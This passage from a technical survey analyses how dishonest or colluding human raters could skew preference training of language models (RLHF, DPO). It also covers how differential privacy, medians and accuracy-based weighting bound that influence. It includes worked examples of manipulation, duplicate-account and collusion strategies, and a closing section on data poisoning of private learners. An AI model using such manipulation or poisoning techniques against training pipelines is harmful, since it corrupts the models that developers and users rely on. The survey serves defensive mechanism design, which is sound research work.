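| 100 | 1,000 | 1.7 | 0.69 |
| 500 | 200 | 8.4 | 1.00 |

In this example, a rater's ε is about 1,678 times their share of the labels. Asking the same 200 raters for ten times as many labels leaves each rater's ε at 8.4, because every share stays the same. To reduce ε to 0.1, the developer would need about 16,800 raters, however many labels each one submits. A developer with a fixed budget for labels gets a better guarantee by hiring more raters and asking each for fewer labels.

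A bound of 1.00 means only that the theorem gives no protection, and the actual effect can be much smaller. Suppose the 100,000 comparisons cover ten features evenly, and all raters but one are indifferent and label at random. The remaining rater labels 500 comparisons and always marks the more cautious answer as better. Suppose also that the reference model is equally likely to give two answers, one as cautious as possible and the other as incautious as possible. The trained policy picks the cautious one about 62% of the time, compared with 50% if this rater had also labelled at random. At β = 1, it would pick the cautious one only about 51% of the time.

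A rater with half a percent of the labels can therefore have a noticeable effect, but one far smaller than the worst case allows. A rater who favours caution would cause part of this shift by labelling honestly, so exaggeration would add less than 12 percentage points.

### One response, or the whole model

The theorem covers a single sampled response. For T responses, Zhang and colleagues add up the values of ε to get Tε. At 0.017 per label, a thousand responses give a total of 17, even for a rater who changed only one label. They acknowledge that this is a weaker kind of privacy than protecting the policy itself, which lets a developer sample any number of responses without further privacy loss.

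The single-response guarantee is still enough for a rater who assigns each response a value between 0 and 1 and cares about the average over everything the model writes. By linearity of expectation, the rater's gain in that average from lying is the average of the gains for single responses, so it can't exceed the largest of them. The limit on this gain therefore doesn't grow with the number of responses. Zhang and colleagues don't discuss incentives, so this is an inference from their theorem. It also assumes that other people don't change their behaviour in reaction to the responses.

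The argument fails for a rater whose utility isn't an average. Someone who wants the model to recommend a product at least once in a million responses could gain a lot from a tiny change in the model's output probabilities. So could a rater who wants a measured refusal rate to fall just below a regulator's threshold.

The argument also fails for someone who cares about the released model weights. The ideal policy is random only when it produces a response. Its probabilities are an exact function of the labels, so anyone with the weights can calculate them and detect even a small change. The earlier mechanism that reported an exact mean had the same problem.

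The guarantee also depends on how the developer generates responses. Some applications always use the most likely continuation, and the guarantee no longer holds for them. Others sample likely answers more often than the trained policy would, which has much the same effect as lowering β.

### How realistic the assumptions are

The linear reward function is the easiest assumption to test against practice. Developers sometimes freeze a language model and train only a linear layer on top of it, but that layer has far more than ten features. Cho and Sun (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling*, used a small model with 2,048 features and trained on 32,000 comparisons. With B = 1, k₁ = 1 and β = 0.1, the label-level bound for a model of that size would be about 10.7, which would guarantee nothing even for a rater who submitted a single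 label. If the developer trains the whole reward model, the reward is no longer linear in fixed features and the theorem doesn't apply.

B = 1 is also restrictive, because it limits agreement among raters to 88% on any comparison. B = 2 raises that limit to 98%, but it also raises the factor 2 + 2e^(2B) from 17 to 111.

A large dataset is unlikely to cover every direction well. If one direction has 100 times less data than even coverage would give it, perhaps because few prompts concern a particular medical question, then k₁ is at least 100 and the bound rises from 0.017 to 1.7 per label. The larger bound reflects a real weakness, since one rater can have a lot of influence over a subject with few labels from other raters.

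Zhang and colleagues partly address poor coverage by subtracting a penalty from the reward of answers that the data cover badly. The policy then rarely gives such answers, and a small δ can account for the remaining risk. But their formula for δ multiplies by the number of possible answers. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or word fragments), there are more than 10^469 possible 100-token answers, so the penalty would have to be enormous to make δ small.

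Real training also doesn't reach the ideal policy. Zhang and colleagues show that ε increases by at most 2c if the trained policy's probability for every answer is within a factor of e^c of the ideal one. For long answers, c can be large. If the probability of each word is off by 1%, always in the same direction, the probability of a 200-word answer changes by a factor of about e², which would add up to 4 to ε. The errors might largely cancel when the developer compares two training runs, but the theorem must also cover cases where they don't.

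KL regularisation therefore provides useful stability when there are few features, many raters and good coverage, but it doesn't by itself give a meaningful guarantee for a modern language model.

### Adding noise to the labels

Adding noise can give developers a guarantee that doesn't depend on features or coverage. The simplest method is randomised response, the coin-flipping technique from survey research. *Square χPO* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) analyses a version for preference labels that reverses each label with probability 1/(1 + e^ε), which is 27% at ε = 1 and 47.5% at ε = 0.1.

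The developer corrects for the reversals by coding the labels as +1 and −1 and multiplying them by

(e^ε + 1)/(e^ε − 1).

This factor is 2.2 at ε = 1 and 20 at ε = 0.1. The corrected labels are right on average but much noisier. To estimate an average preference as precisely as before, the developer needs more labels by roughly the square of the factor, which is 4.7 times as many at ε = 1 and 400 times as many at ε = 0.1.

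Because the noise enters before training, it protects the weights and any number of responses. If the random reversal happens on the rater's device, the developer's staff never see the true labels either. But a dishonest rater could then skip the reversal. The developer would still multiply that label by the correction factor, so at ε = 0.1 it would count as much as 20 honest labels. Zhou and colleagues also find in theory that corrupting labels after randomisation does more harm than corrupting them before it. A developer that wants to limit the gain from lying should therefore randomise the labels itself.

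Zhou and colleagues also replace the usual logarithmic loss, which can be arbitrarily large for one surprising label, with a squared loss. The squared difference between a predicted probability and a label never exceeds 1. With their method, the error that label privacy adds grows as slowly as possible, and the theory also covers nonlinear rewards.

*Differential Privacy Protected Preference Alignment on Survey Derived Data* (2026) supports randomising labels. On preference data from surveys, label-level methods had lower prediction error with less privacy loss than DP-SGD, the standard method for private training. DP-SGD limits how much each record can contribute to a training step and adds random noise to the total, so it also hides the record's text, which may not be sensitive. Randomised response also did better than an exponential mechanism for choosing labels. The paper suggests that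 the mechanism's score may have poorly matched the final training objective.

### Adding noise during training

Jiang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment*, add the noise inside DPO. Given two answers, DPO changes the model's parameters in the direction that increases the policy's margin in favour of the first answer if the rater prefers it, and in the opposite direction otherwise. The rater's label affects only the direction and size of the step along a line that the text determines. Their method, PrivDPO, therefore multiplies each comparison's training objective by a random factor, without adding noise in the billions of other directions in which the model could change.

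The random factors leave the training step unchanged on average, whereas ordinary label reversal without a correction biases DPO. Jiang and colleagues applied the method to models from three families, with 3 to 32 billion parameters. They report consistently better results than other private methods, with no notable loss of quality or speed. The guarantee covers one reversed label. If training makes several passes over the data with fresh noise, the ε values add up.

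Cho and Sun add all the noise while training the reward model, which they train once with DP-SGD and then use without returning to the labels. The guarantee therefore covers the released reward model and everything the developer later does with it, including choosing the highest-scoring of several answers with no further randomness. This avoids the main weakness of relying on the policy's own randomness.

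The experiment used HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of conversations in which one of two replies is marked as better. The researchers froze Gemma-2B-IT, a model with about 2 billion parameters, and trained a linear layer with 2,049 parameters on 32,000 comparisons. They then measured how often each method scored the preferred reply higher on 8,000 new comparisons. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

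| Method | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 | ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private reward model | 58.9% | 59.4% | 59.7% |
| Private DPO | 51.9% | 51.9% | 52.0% |
| Private reward model and private policy training | 53.0% | 52.9% | 52.8% |

The two comparison methods trained 102,400 parameters each and used the policy's own probabilities as scores, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of where the noise is added. The table also has no result without privacy, so it doesn't show how much the noise reduced accuracy. But accuracy rose by less than one percentage point when ε quadrupled. Cho and Sun think the frozen features, rather than the noise, are now the main limit on accuracy.

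Their theory also suggests that noise can add little error when there are many labels. For a linear reward and D labels, the shortfall from the ideal policy has a learning term on the order of d/(βD) and a privacy term on the order of d/(βD²ε²). Ignoring constants and logarithms, the two are equal when D = 1/ε², which is only 100 labels at ε = 0.1.

This guarantee covers one record, which consists of a prompt, two answers and a label. Protecting the whole record rather than only the label matters when the people who submit preferences also write the prompts, as chatbot users do. But the guarantee doesn't cover a rater with many records. To give a rater with s records a total of ε, the developer must use ε/s for each record, and the two terms are then equal at D = s²/ε². For 500 records per rater and a total ε of 0.5, D is a million comparisons, which takes 2,000 raters.

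### Protecting everything a rater submits

Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, designed a method that directly protects all of one rater's labels. They first show why randomised response works badly for this. If a rater gives 50 labels and has a total ε of 3, each label gets an ε of 0.06, so the developer must reverse 48.5% of the labels. Doubling every rater's labels increases the error bound by a factor of √2, despite the extra data.

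Their method, AUP-RLHF, treats each rater as a single source of information. In each training step, it does the following:

1. It selects a random group of raters and works out the average change to the reward model that each rater's labels call for.
2. It checks, with some added noise, that most of these changes are close together, and stops training if they aren't.
3. It leaves out raters whose changes are far from the others'.
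4. It averages the remaining changes and adds noise in proportion to how far apart they can be.

Averaging over more labels makes honest raters with similar tastes look more alike, so the method needs less noise. If every rater submits twice as many labels, the error bound shrinks by a factor of √2.

The third step is a problem when raters honestly disagree. The method always keeps a rater whose average change is close to those of at least two thirds of the group, and always drops one who is close to fewer than half. This removes some extreme liars, but also honest people with unusual views. The theory doesn't account for that loss because it assumes that all labels come from one shared reward function.

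In a test on summarising Reddit posts, Zhang, Lei and colleagues used 50 labels from each of 1,800 raters. GPT-4 compared the resulting summaries with those from the model before preference training. With Gemma-2-2B as the base model, AUP-RLHF won 39% of these comparisons at ε = 3 and 63% at ε = 8. Every private method they tried won less than half at ε = 3, so the developer would have done better to skip preference training at that setting.

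Neither ε = 3 nor ε = 8 gives useful protection against lying, because the general bounds on a rater's gain are 0.905 and 0.999 respectively. At ε = 1, the bound is still 0.46. At ε = 3, AUP-RLHF needed less than half as much noise as a simpler method that limits each rater's contribution, but at ε = 1 it needed slightly more (2.43 against 2.40 with 50 labels per rater).

Better methods may be possible. Zhang, Lei and colleagues prove a lower bound on any method's error, and the part of that bound due to privacy is smaller than their method's error by a factor of d, the number of features. More raters would also help, because with n raters the privacy part of the error shrinks as 1/n, faster than the ordinary learning error, which shrinks as 1/√n.

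| Source | What the guarantee protects | Where the randomness enters | Values of ε tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | One label, for one response | Sampling the response | None |
| Zhou and colleagues, label version | One label | Labels | None given |
| Jiang and colleagues | One label | Training objective | Several, for models up to 32 billion parameters |
| Cho and Sun | One record | Reward model | 0.5, 1 and 2 |
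| Zhang, Lei and colleagues | All of one rater's labels | Each rater's average contribution | 3 and 8 |

Only the last of these protects a whole rater, and later work has mostly protected other units. The two 2026 methods in the table protect a label or a record, the survey study randomises single labels, and *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) protects prompts. These are reasonable choices for keeping data confidential, but they only weakly limit what a rater with many labels or records could gain by lying.

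These experiments measured prediction accuracy, rewards and the quality of the model's answers, but not how much a rater could gain by misreporting. A direct test would be to train the model once with a rater's honest labels and once with exaggerated ones, and compare the two models by that rater's true preferences. With a frozen model and a linear reward layer, each training run would take little compute, but a developer would need many runs to distinguish a small gain from the added noise.

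## How stability compares with medians and accuracy-based weights

Private training limits what a rater can gain by lying, but it isn't designed to make lying pointless or to identify who lied. Other researchers have tried to do both. A median can make exaggeration useless, and accuracy-based weights reduce the influence of raters whose reports turn out to be wrong.

### How one rater can ruin a model

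Kleine Buening and colleagues show with small examples that raters can gain by lying under two published methods for combining their preferences. Pessimistic Social Welfare is meant to choose the model with the highest average reward across raters, and MaxMin-RLHF the model that is best for the worst-off rater.

Suppose a model can give answer A, with 0.5 units each of detail and caution, or answer B, with 0.75 units of detail and no caution. Rater 1 values only detail and rater 2 values only caution. If both are honest, A's total value is 1 and B's is 0.75, so the first method picks A and rater 1 gets 0.5. If rater 1 instead claims to dislike caution as much as they like detail, A appears worthless to them, its total falls to 0.5, and the method picks B. Rater 1 then gets 0.75 and rater 2 gets nothing. The same lie works against MaxMin-RLHF if rater 2 values both features equally.

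The worst case needs a third feature that no rater cares about, such as the number of exclamation marks. Suppose there are eleven raters. Ten value only detail, with a weight of 0.1 each, and the eleventh values only caution, with a weight of 1. Answer A has 0.9999 units of detail and nothing else. Answer B has 0.01 units of caution and 0.99995 units of exclamation marks. Honest reports give A a total of 0.9999 and B a total of 0.01, so A wins. If the eleventh rater claims to care only about exclamation marks, with a weight of 1, B's total becomes 0.99995 and B wins. The eleventh rater gains 0.01, while the other ten's combined value falls from 0.9999 to 0.

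A limit on the gain from lying would not rule out a lie that harms honest raters but gains the liar little. Differential privacy gives more protection because it limits how much one report can change anyone's expected utility, including that of the honest raters.

The example also depends on the honest raters using only a tenth of the strength that the method allows. If the developer rescaled every rater's weights to the same overall strength, A would win by about ten to one. But the lie would still work in the two-rater example, where B would win by 0.53 to 0.50 even after rescaling.

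### Why exact honesty can cost so much

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that any exactly truthful method can lose at least (n − 1)/n of the best possible average welfare, where n is the number of raters. With ten raters, that is 90%. More labels don't help. The proof turns preference training into an election:

1. Each candidate becomes a possible answer to a single prompt, with a feature of its own. A voter's first choice gets a reward of 1, their second choice just under 1, and all the others close to 0.
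2. The winner of the election is whichever answer the training method picks. If raters can't gain by lying to the method, voters can't gain by lying in the election.
3. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a deterministic rule with this property either follows one fixed voter or can elect only two of the candidates.
4. If it follows one voter, suppose that voter's first choice is everyone else's last, and everyone else's first choice is that voter's second. The average reward is about 1/n when it could have been nearly 1. If the rule can elect only two candidates, suppose that every voter ranks both of them near the bottom. The average reward is then close to 0.

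For randomised methods, the proof uses a theorem that Allan Gibbard published in 1977. *Stronger Impossibility Results for Strategy-Proof Voting with i.i.d. Beliefs* (2015) states that every truthful randomised rule is a lottery over rules, each of which either depends on one voter or has only two possible winners. Suppose each voter has a different first choice, but all of them have the same second choice, which is worth nearly 1 to everyone. Electing the first choice of a randomly chosen voter never elects this candidate, and the average reward is again about 1/n.

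This second half of the proof has a gap. Gibbard's theorem is about rules that keep voters honest however strong or weak their preferences are, but the reduction guarantees honesty only for voters who like their second choice almost as much as their first. For example, a rule could usually elect the candidate whom most voters put in their top two, but occasionally draw one ballot and elect its first choice or, less often, its second. This rule keeps those voters honest and usually elects the compromise. The proof therefore establishes the bound for deterministic methods and for random ballots, but a randomised method that takes the strength of preferences into account might do better.

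### Escaping the bound with a small gain

The bound is severe because exact truthfulness rules out even the smallest incentive to lie. In the compromise example, every voter would gain a tiny amount if their own favourite won instead. A designer who tolerates such small gains from lying can elect the compromise.

Suppose 1,000 raters each have a different favourite, and they choose among those favourites and one compromise. The exponential mechanism with ε = 0.1 gives the compromise about e^50 times the weight of any favourite, so the compromise almost always wins. Average welfare is close to 1, compared with 0.001 for a random ballot, and no rater can gain more than 0.05 by lying. With 100 raters, the compromise wins 59% of the time, and with 20 raters, only 11%.

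Birrell and Pass (2011), in *Approximately Strategy-Proof Voting*, proved a general result of this kind. For any deterministic voting rule, they count how many votes would have to change for each candidate to win. They then hold a lottery in which a candidate's chance falls linearly with that number until it reaches zero. With three candidates and ε = 0.001, a candidate who needs more than about 12,000 votes to change has no chance, however large the electorate. In an election with 100 million voters, that is probably within the margin of ordinary counting errors. Like the random ballot, the lottery limits each voter's influence in total variation distance but isn't ε-differentially private.

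A second version uses the exponential mechanism with the same distance measure. With 100 million voters, three candidates and ε = 0.005, the chance of electing someone more than 5,000 votes from winning is below one in 100,000. But with 100 voters and the same ε, even a unanimous favourite would win only 36% of the time.

When a rule works by limiting influence, ε can't usefully be much smaller than 1/n, because if one vote shifts the probabilities by at most ε, changing all n votes shifts them by at most nε. Birrell and Pass claim more strongly that for ε far below 1/n, every ε-truthful rule is one of Gibbard's lotteries. Their proof assumes that each voter's utilities are evenly spaced, and the claim is false in general. A rule that uses plurality voting with probability ε and a random ballot otherwise is ε-truthful for every ε, but it isn't one of those lotteries. When ε is that small,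 though, the rule is almost the same as a random ballot, so the practical lesson doesn't change.

### A median for each feature

Kleine Buening and colleagues escape the bound in another way, by restricting the choices open to the developer. Their method is called Pessimistic Median of MLEs, where MLE stands for maximum likelihood estimate, the set of weights that best explains a rater's labels. It has four steps:

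1. Fit a separate reward function to each rater's labels, with one weight for each feature.
2. Work out which other weights are also consistent with that rater's labels. More labels leave a narrower range.
3. For each feature, take the median of the raters' weights. Since the weights are uncertain, keep every median that the ranges allow.
4. Score each possible model by its reward under the least favourable of these medians, and choose the model with the highest score.

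The guarantee requires the average feature values of all possible models to fill a box, or hyperrectangle, meaning the developer must be able to raise or lower any feature without affecting the others. The best model then maximizes every feature with a positive median weight and minimizes every feature with a negative one. Only the sign of each median matters, so the method in effect holds a separate majority vote on each feature. Each vote has two options, which is why the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem doesn't apply. A rater who slightly prefers more caution has the same influence as one who strongly prefers it, so exaggerating gains nothing.

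Without the box, medians can reward lying. Suppose three raters compare answers A and B from the two-rater example, and their weights for detail and caution are (0.5, 0.2), (0.3, 0.3) and (0.9, 0.6). The medians are 0.5 and 0.3, so A wins by 0.4 to 0.375. The first rater prefers B and can make it win by reporting a weight of 0.9 for detail. That raises the median for detail to 0.9, and B wins by 0.675 to 0.6. Real features often involve trade-offs like the one between A and B. For example, an answer can't be both complete and very short.

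When the box assumption holds and the developer knows every rater's weights, honesty is exactly optimal. The remaining gain from lying comes from estimation error, and the method adds no randomness of its own. A rater with a slight taste for caution may happen to give labels that leave the sign of their weight unclear. By answering as someone with a strong taste for caution would, they can make the sign clear. With d features and s labels per rater, the gain is with high probability at most on the order of

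κ · √(d/s),

ignoring logarithms. The factor κ measures how well a rater's labels cover every model that the method might produce. Covering only the best model isn't enough, since a lie could lead to a quite different one. With ten features and κ = 1, and leaving out the constant, the bound is 0.14 for 500 labels per rater and 0.05 for 4,000. Adding raters doesn't reduce it. In the KL-regularised policy it was the other way round: hiring more raters improved the guarantee, and asking the same raters for more labels did not.

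The lies that benefit a rater here are fairly harmless. A rater following a dominant strategy may exaggerate a preference but won't reverse it. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove the same bound on welfare loss for such raters as for honest ones.

That limit is on the order of

√(d/n) + n · √(d/s),

if the labels cover the best model well. The first term reflects the difference between a median and a mean, and the second reflects estimation error. With ten features and 1,000 raters, the first term is 0.1. To bring the second down to 0.1 as well, each rater would have to submit a billion labels. The factor n is there because the proof adds up all the raters' estimation errors, which is far too cautious, since a median can't move further than the largest single error. If the labels cover all features evenly, this observation replaces n with about √d. The requirement then falls to about 10,000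 labels per rater, which is still a lot.

The first term has a more serious problem, because the proof treats the median of a large group as close to its mean, which is true only if tastes are roughly symmetric. Suppose 70% of raters have a weight of 0.1 for some feature and 30% have a weight of −1. The median is 0.1 and the mean is −0.23. If the feature can range from −1 to 1, the median method sets it to 1, for an average welfare of −0.23. A setting of −1 would give 0.23, and hiring more raters doesn't close this gap.

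### A vote on each question

A newer proposal doesn't need the box. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, also assume that each rater's utility is a weighted sum of known features, but they judge a model by its average effect over all the questions it will face. They prove that a developer can get exact truthfulness by working out each rater's votes from their reported tastes and holding a separate vote on each question, provided that an extra vote for an answer never makes it less likely. The votes reflect only which answer a rater prefers, not how strongly, and the questions contribute separately to the rater's total utility, so a lie can only move some answers away from what the rater prefers.

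One such rule picks a rater at random for each question and gives the answer that rater prefers. A single trained model can reproduce the rule's average effects, either exactly or as closely as the developer likes.

Ordinary RLHF has the same average effect as drawing a random rater for each question, provided that the training questions match those the model will later face and raters always choose the answer they prefer. Honest labelling is then exactly optimal. Real raters are less consistent, and one could gain some influence by answering more consistently than their true tastes warrant. The RLHF result doesn't contradict the two-rater example, because that example uses Pessimistic Social Welfare, which estimates how strongly each rater feels and then always gives the answer with the highest total.

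Votes don't record how strong preferences are, so a minority with strong preferences can lose badly. In the example where raters split 70% to 30%, a randomly chosen rater sides with the majority 70% of the time, so average welfare is −0.09, which is better than the median's −0.23 but well below the possible 0.23. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that in such cases the random-rater rule's share of the best possible welfare can be arbitrarily small.

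They also estimated the loss from real choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and language model responses. The rule lost only a limited share of the best possible welfare in all four datasets, because none combined a nearly indifferent majority with a strongly opposed minority to the extent the proof requires. But some of the 2,387 people who had compared language model responses were worse off than if the model had chosen at random. The same was true under ordinary RLHF and under the model with the highest total welfare.

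A mechanism that limits each rater's influence can still take account of how strongly raters feel. With 1,000 raters and ε = 0.1, the exponential mechanism would almost always choose the setting that the minority strongly prefers. But this outcome depends on the majority reporting truthfully that they hardly care. Each of them would gain almost nothing by exaggerating, but if all 700 did, the choice would be reversed.

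### Weights that reward accuracy

Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, treat raters as forecasters. In each round, which might be a week, every rater sees pairs of answers and reports the probability that the first answer in each pair is the preferred one. The developer trains the model on a weighted average of these reports, then learns from customers' experience which answers they actually preferred. Each rater's weight is then multiplied by

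1 − α · (average squared error),

where α is a step size. Raters who predict customers' preferences well gradually gain influence relative to the others.

With N raters and T rounds, the regret is on the order of √T. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Hao and Duan, 2026), an extended version, gives an explicit bound of 3√(T ln N / 2). For ten raters, the bound is 322 after 10,000 rounds, which would take almost two centuries at one round per week. After one year of weekly rounds the bound is 23, whereas a developer who ignored the raters and always predicted 50% would have a regret of at most 13. The bound falls below that developer's maximum regret only after about three years.

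The proof of honesty assumes that raters want to maximise the sum of their raw weights over all rounds. Under that assumption, the squared error keeps them honest, as in the model of Roughgarden and Schrijvers. But a rater's influence on the average depends on their share of the total weight. Mortazavi and colleagues explain that this distorts the incentive, because the total also depends on the outcomes.

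The earlier example from Freeman and colleagues, in which one expert believes 0.5 and nine rivals report 0, also applies here. With α = 0.2, about the recommended value for a year of weekly rounds, the expert does best by reporting 0.54, but this lie raises their expected share by only about 0.004 percentage points. So with a small step size, the mechanism is approximately but not exactly truthful for raters who want influence.

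Freeman and colleagues' own rule avoids the distortion by updating the shares directly. It multiplies each share by

1 − η · (own loss − weighted average loss of all raters).

The new shares always add up to 1, so the learner never has to rescale them, and honesty is exactly optimal for a rater who cares about their share in the next round. The rule also works when the learner averages the reports, as Hao and Duan do. Its regret bound for ten raters and 10,000 rounds is 303, slightly better than theirs.

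Neither rule deals with raters who want influence so they can change the training labels. A rater with 10% of the total weight who reports 1 instead of 0.6 immediately moves the label by 0.04. Someone who cares about one topic could build up weight with honest reports on other topics and then use it to shift the labels on that one.

The same difference in motives explains why researchers disagree about medians. Hao and Duan's 2024 paper finds that raters misreport under a median because they want their own report to be selected and so move it towards the others'. In Kleine Buening and colleagues' model, raters care only about the result, so they report honestly under a median on a single scale.

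Reweighting also needs something to check the reports against. When customers' preferences are the standard, an honest rater with unusual tastes loses influence unless they report what customers would like instead of their own preferences. The 2026 version covers only questions with a factual answer, such as whether a road was congested, which road sensors can later confirm. It also allows for faulty checks. If a check is wrong with probability 5%, a rater's best report moves by at most 0.05, and the bound on regret per round rises by 0.1.

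The experiments provide little evidence about human raters. The 2024 simulations generated both the raters' preferences and the "true" ones at random. The 2026 paper adds a test in which GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, learned to tell whether radio channels were busy. The reports in that test came from radio measurements, not from people who might gain by lying.

### Which method suits which problem

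*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) still lists designing preference collection to withstand manipulation as an unsolved problem. In the table, n is the number of raters, N the number of options (or of raters, when the developer weights them), d the number of features and s the number of labels per rater. The orders of magnitude leave out constants and logarithms.

| | Bounded influence | Pessimistic median | Accuracy-based weights |
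|---|---|---|---|
| Assumption about raters | They care about the outcome, in any way | They value known features that the developer can set independently | They want a high raw weight |
| Needs a ground truth | No | No | Yes |
| Remaining gain from lying | At most tanh(ε/2) of what is at stake | About κ√(d/s), from estimation error | None in raw weight, a little in share, no limit for raters who want to steer the model |
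| Cost | Average welfare loss of at most 2 ln(N)/(εn) with the exponential mechanism | Welfare loss of about √(d/n) + n√(d/s), if tastes are symmetric | Regret of at most 3√(T ln N / 2) |
| With few raters | Close to a random choice | Still nearly truthful, but the median may be far from the mean | Works if at least one rater is accurate |

Bounded influence is of little use to a developer with five expert raters, because the noise would obscure their views. A median is the better choice if the developer is choosing a few independent settings, and accuracy-based weights are better if later events will show who was right. With thousands of raters and a question of taste, bounded influence requires the fewest assumptions and is the only one of the three whose guarantee doesn't depend on what raters want the model to do.

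Developers can also combine these methods by applying Xiao's noisy median to the vote on each feature, if the features are independent. When the developer knows each rater's preferred direction, honesty is still exactly optimal, and the noise also limits how much any one rater can change the model.

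## Groups of raters, duplicate accounts and shared aims

A limit on one rater's influence still lets several raters achieve more by acting together. If m raters lie at once, the single-rater proof extends to them by changing their reports one at a time. Each change multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, so m changes multiply it by at most e^(mε). With mε in place of ε, the earlier formula shows that no member of the group can gain more than

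tanh(mε/2)

of everything at stake. For a small group, this is about m times the bound for one rater.

| Raters lying together, m | mε at ε = 0.01 | Most any member could gain | Most a sponsor with $1 million at stake could pay each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.5% | $5,000 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 5% | $5,000 |
| 50 | 0.5 | 24% | $4,900 |
| 100 | 1 | 46% | $4,600 |
| 300 | 3 | 91% | $3,000 |

The last column describes an outsider who hires raters to lie and won't pay more than the lies can be worth. McSherry and Talwar apply the group bound to the sum of the members' utilities. Payments between members cancel in that sum, so a group can't get around the bound by compensating members who lose from the plan.

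### Raters who agree to lie

McSherry and Talwar counted this gradual weakening as an advantage, and their abstract describes private mechanisms as "automatically resilient to coalitions". Pai and Roth point out that exactly truthful mechanisms in general offer no guarantee against collusion. Two people can be enough to defeat such a mechanism. In a Vickrey auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, so nobody can gain by lying alone. Suppose three bidders value a picture at 1, 0.9 and 0.1. If the second agrees to bid 0.1, the winner pays 0.1 instead of 0.9 and can share the 0.8 saved with the second bidder.

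Raters can also gain by lying together without money under the feature-by-feature median of Kleine Buening and colleagues. Suppose the developer can set a model's detail and caution anywhere from −1 to 1. Rater 1 has a weight of 0.9 for detail and −0.1 for caution, rater 2 has the reverse, and rater 3 dislikes both. If all three report honestly, the median for both features is −1, and raters 1 and 2 each get a utility of −0.8. If raters 1 and 2 both claim to want more of both features, both medians rise to 1 and each gets 0.8. Neither could have gained by lying alone. Under a differentially private mechanism with ε = 0.01, two raters who lie together could each gain at most 1% of the difference between their best and worst outcomes.

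This protection depends on the number of colluders, so it is much less useful against a fixed share of a large pool. Suppose a developer fears that a tenth of the raters will collude and wants to keep their gain below 5%. The group's mε must then be at most 0.1, so the whole pool's nε is at most 1, which also limits how much the mechanism can respond to all the raters together. Even if every rater changed their mind at once, the probability of any outcome could move by at most 46 percentage points.

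A coalition that agrees to lie may struggle to keep its members to the agreement. If one member of a 100-person coalition secretly reports honestly, the coalition's chance of getting its preferred outcome falls by at most half a percentage point at ε = 0.01. A member who finds lying tiresome or risky therefore has little reason to do it. *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025), which studies coordinated users facing a private learner, connects this kind of coordination to the older economic literature on free-riding.

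Group members may coordinate badly even when they are willing. In experiments on groups that coordinate their data to influence an algorithm, *Sync or Sink* (2025) found that poor coordination could cut a group's success rate from 100% to just under 60%. A group twice as large but with four times as much noise could do worse than the smaller one.

### One person with many accounts

Someone who controls 100 accounts can coordinate them without having to persuade, pay or monitor anyone. If the developer sets ε at 0.01 per account, this person's ε is 1 and their possible gain is 46%, although the developer may believe that no rater can gain more than 0.5%. The guarantee still holds for each account, but the assumption that each account belongs to a different person is false.

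The value of an extra account depends on what its owner has at stake. Because tanh(mε/2) is never more than mε/2, each account is worth at most ε/2 of the stake, on average. At ε = 0.01, that limit is 50 cents for a rater who would pay 100 dollars to get their favourite version of a model, so even a small registration cost would make extra accounts unprofitable. For a company with 10 million dollars at stake, the limit is 50,000 dollars. Developers also usually pay raters for their labels, so an extra account may earn money even if it has no effect on the model.

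In *Differential Privacy for the Analyst via Private Equilibrium Computation*, Hsu, Roth and Ullman limit what other analysts can learn about an honest analyst's questions to a database, even if they collude or register several accounts and pool the answers they receive. A developer with dishonest raters has a related but different problem, because the group's combined reports still affect the model.

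### Exaggeration without an agreement

Raters who have never met can distort a result as much as a coalition if they misreport in the same direction. Suppose 2,500 raters report how cautious a model should be, on the earlier scale from 0 to 10. 1,000 of them want a 6 and 1,500 want a 0. The developer takes the mean and adds Laplace noise at ε = 0.01, which has an average size of 0.4 points. As before, a rater's satisfaction is 1 at their preferred setting and falls by 0.1 for each point away from it.

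If everyone is honest, the mean is 2.4. If one of the 1,000 raters whose honest report is 6 reports 10 instead, the mean rises by 0.0016 and that rater's satisfaction rises by 0.00016. But all 1,000 have the same small incentive. If they all report 10, the mean rises to 4.0. Their satisfaction rises from 0.64 to 0.80, while that of the other 1,500 falls from 0.76 to 0.60. The 1,500 can't offset this, because they are already reporting the lowest possible number.

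The mechanism is still ε-truthful, because ε-truthfulness limits only what one rater can gain by changing their report while everyone else's stay fixed, and that gain is almost nothing. It doesn't limit the combined effect of 1,000 reports changing together, which here moves the mean by 1.6 points. The pricing example with 100 buyers had the same structure. Hiring ten times as many raters in the same proportions would make each rater's gain ten times smaller, but the mean would still move by 1.6 points.

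As in the pricing example, a slight dislike of lying would prevent this. If lying lowered each rater's satisfaction by just 0.0002, all 1,000 would report 6 and the mean would stay at 2.4. But raters can cause the same shift without meaning to mislead anyone, for example if unclear instructions lead 1,000 of them to overstate their views.

With the median, the 1,000 raters would have no reason to exaggerate, because the result is 0 whether they report 6 or 10. That result also doesn't reflect their wish for a more cautious model. Taking the median of each feature separately removes the incentive to exaggerate in one direction, but it can fail when two raters trade votes. Bounding each rater's influence protects against small coalitions like this, though widespread exaggeration can still shift the result.

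### Evidence from data poisoning

Researchers have run experiments on a related problem, data poisoning, in which an attacker alters training data to damage a model or cause a particular error. A dishonest rater usually wants a model that suits them better, but the group bound covers both cases because it does not depend on why someone changes the data.

*Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* (Ma, Zhu and Hsu, 2019) studies an attacker who can change k training records. The attacker knows all the data and the learning algorithm, but not the random noise the algorithm will draw. A nonnegative loss measures how far the trained model is from the attacker's goal. If the learner is ε-differentially private, the attacker can't reduce the expected loss below e^(−kε) times its value on clean data. Halving the expected loss therefore requires changing at least 70 records at ε = 0.01,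 or seven at ε = 0.1. At ε = 1, the theorem doesn't rule out halving it with one.

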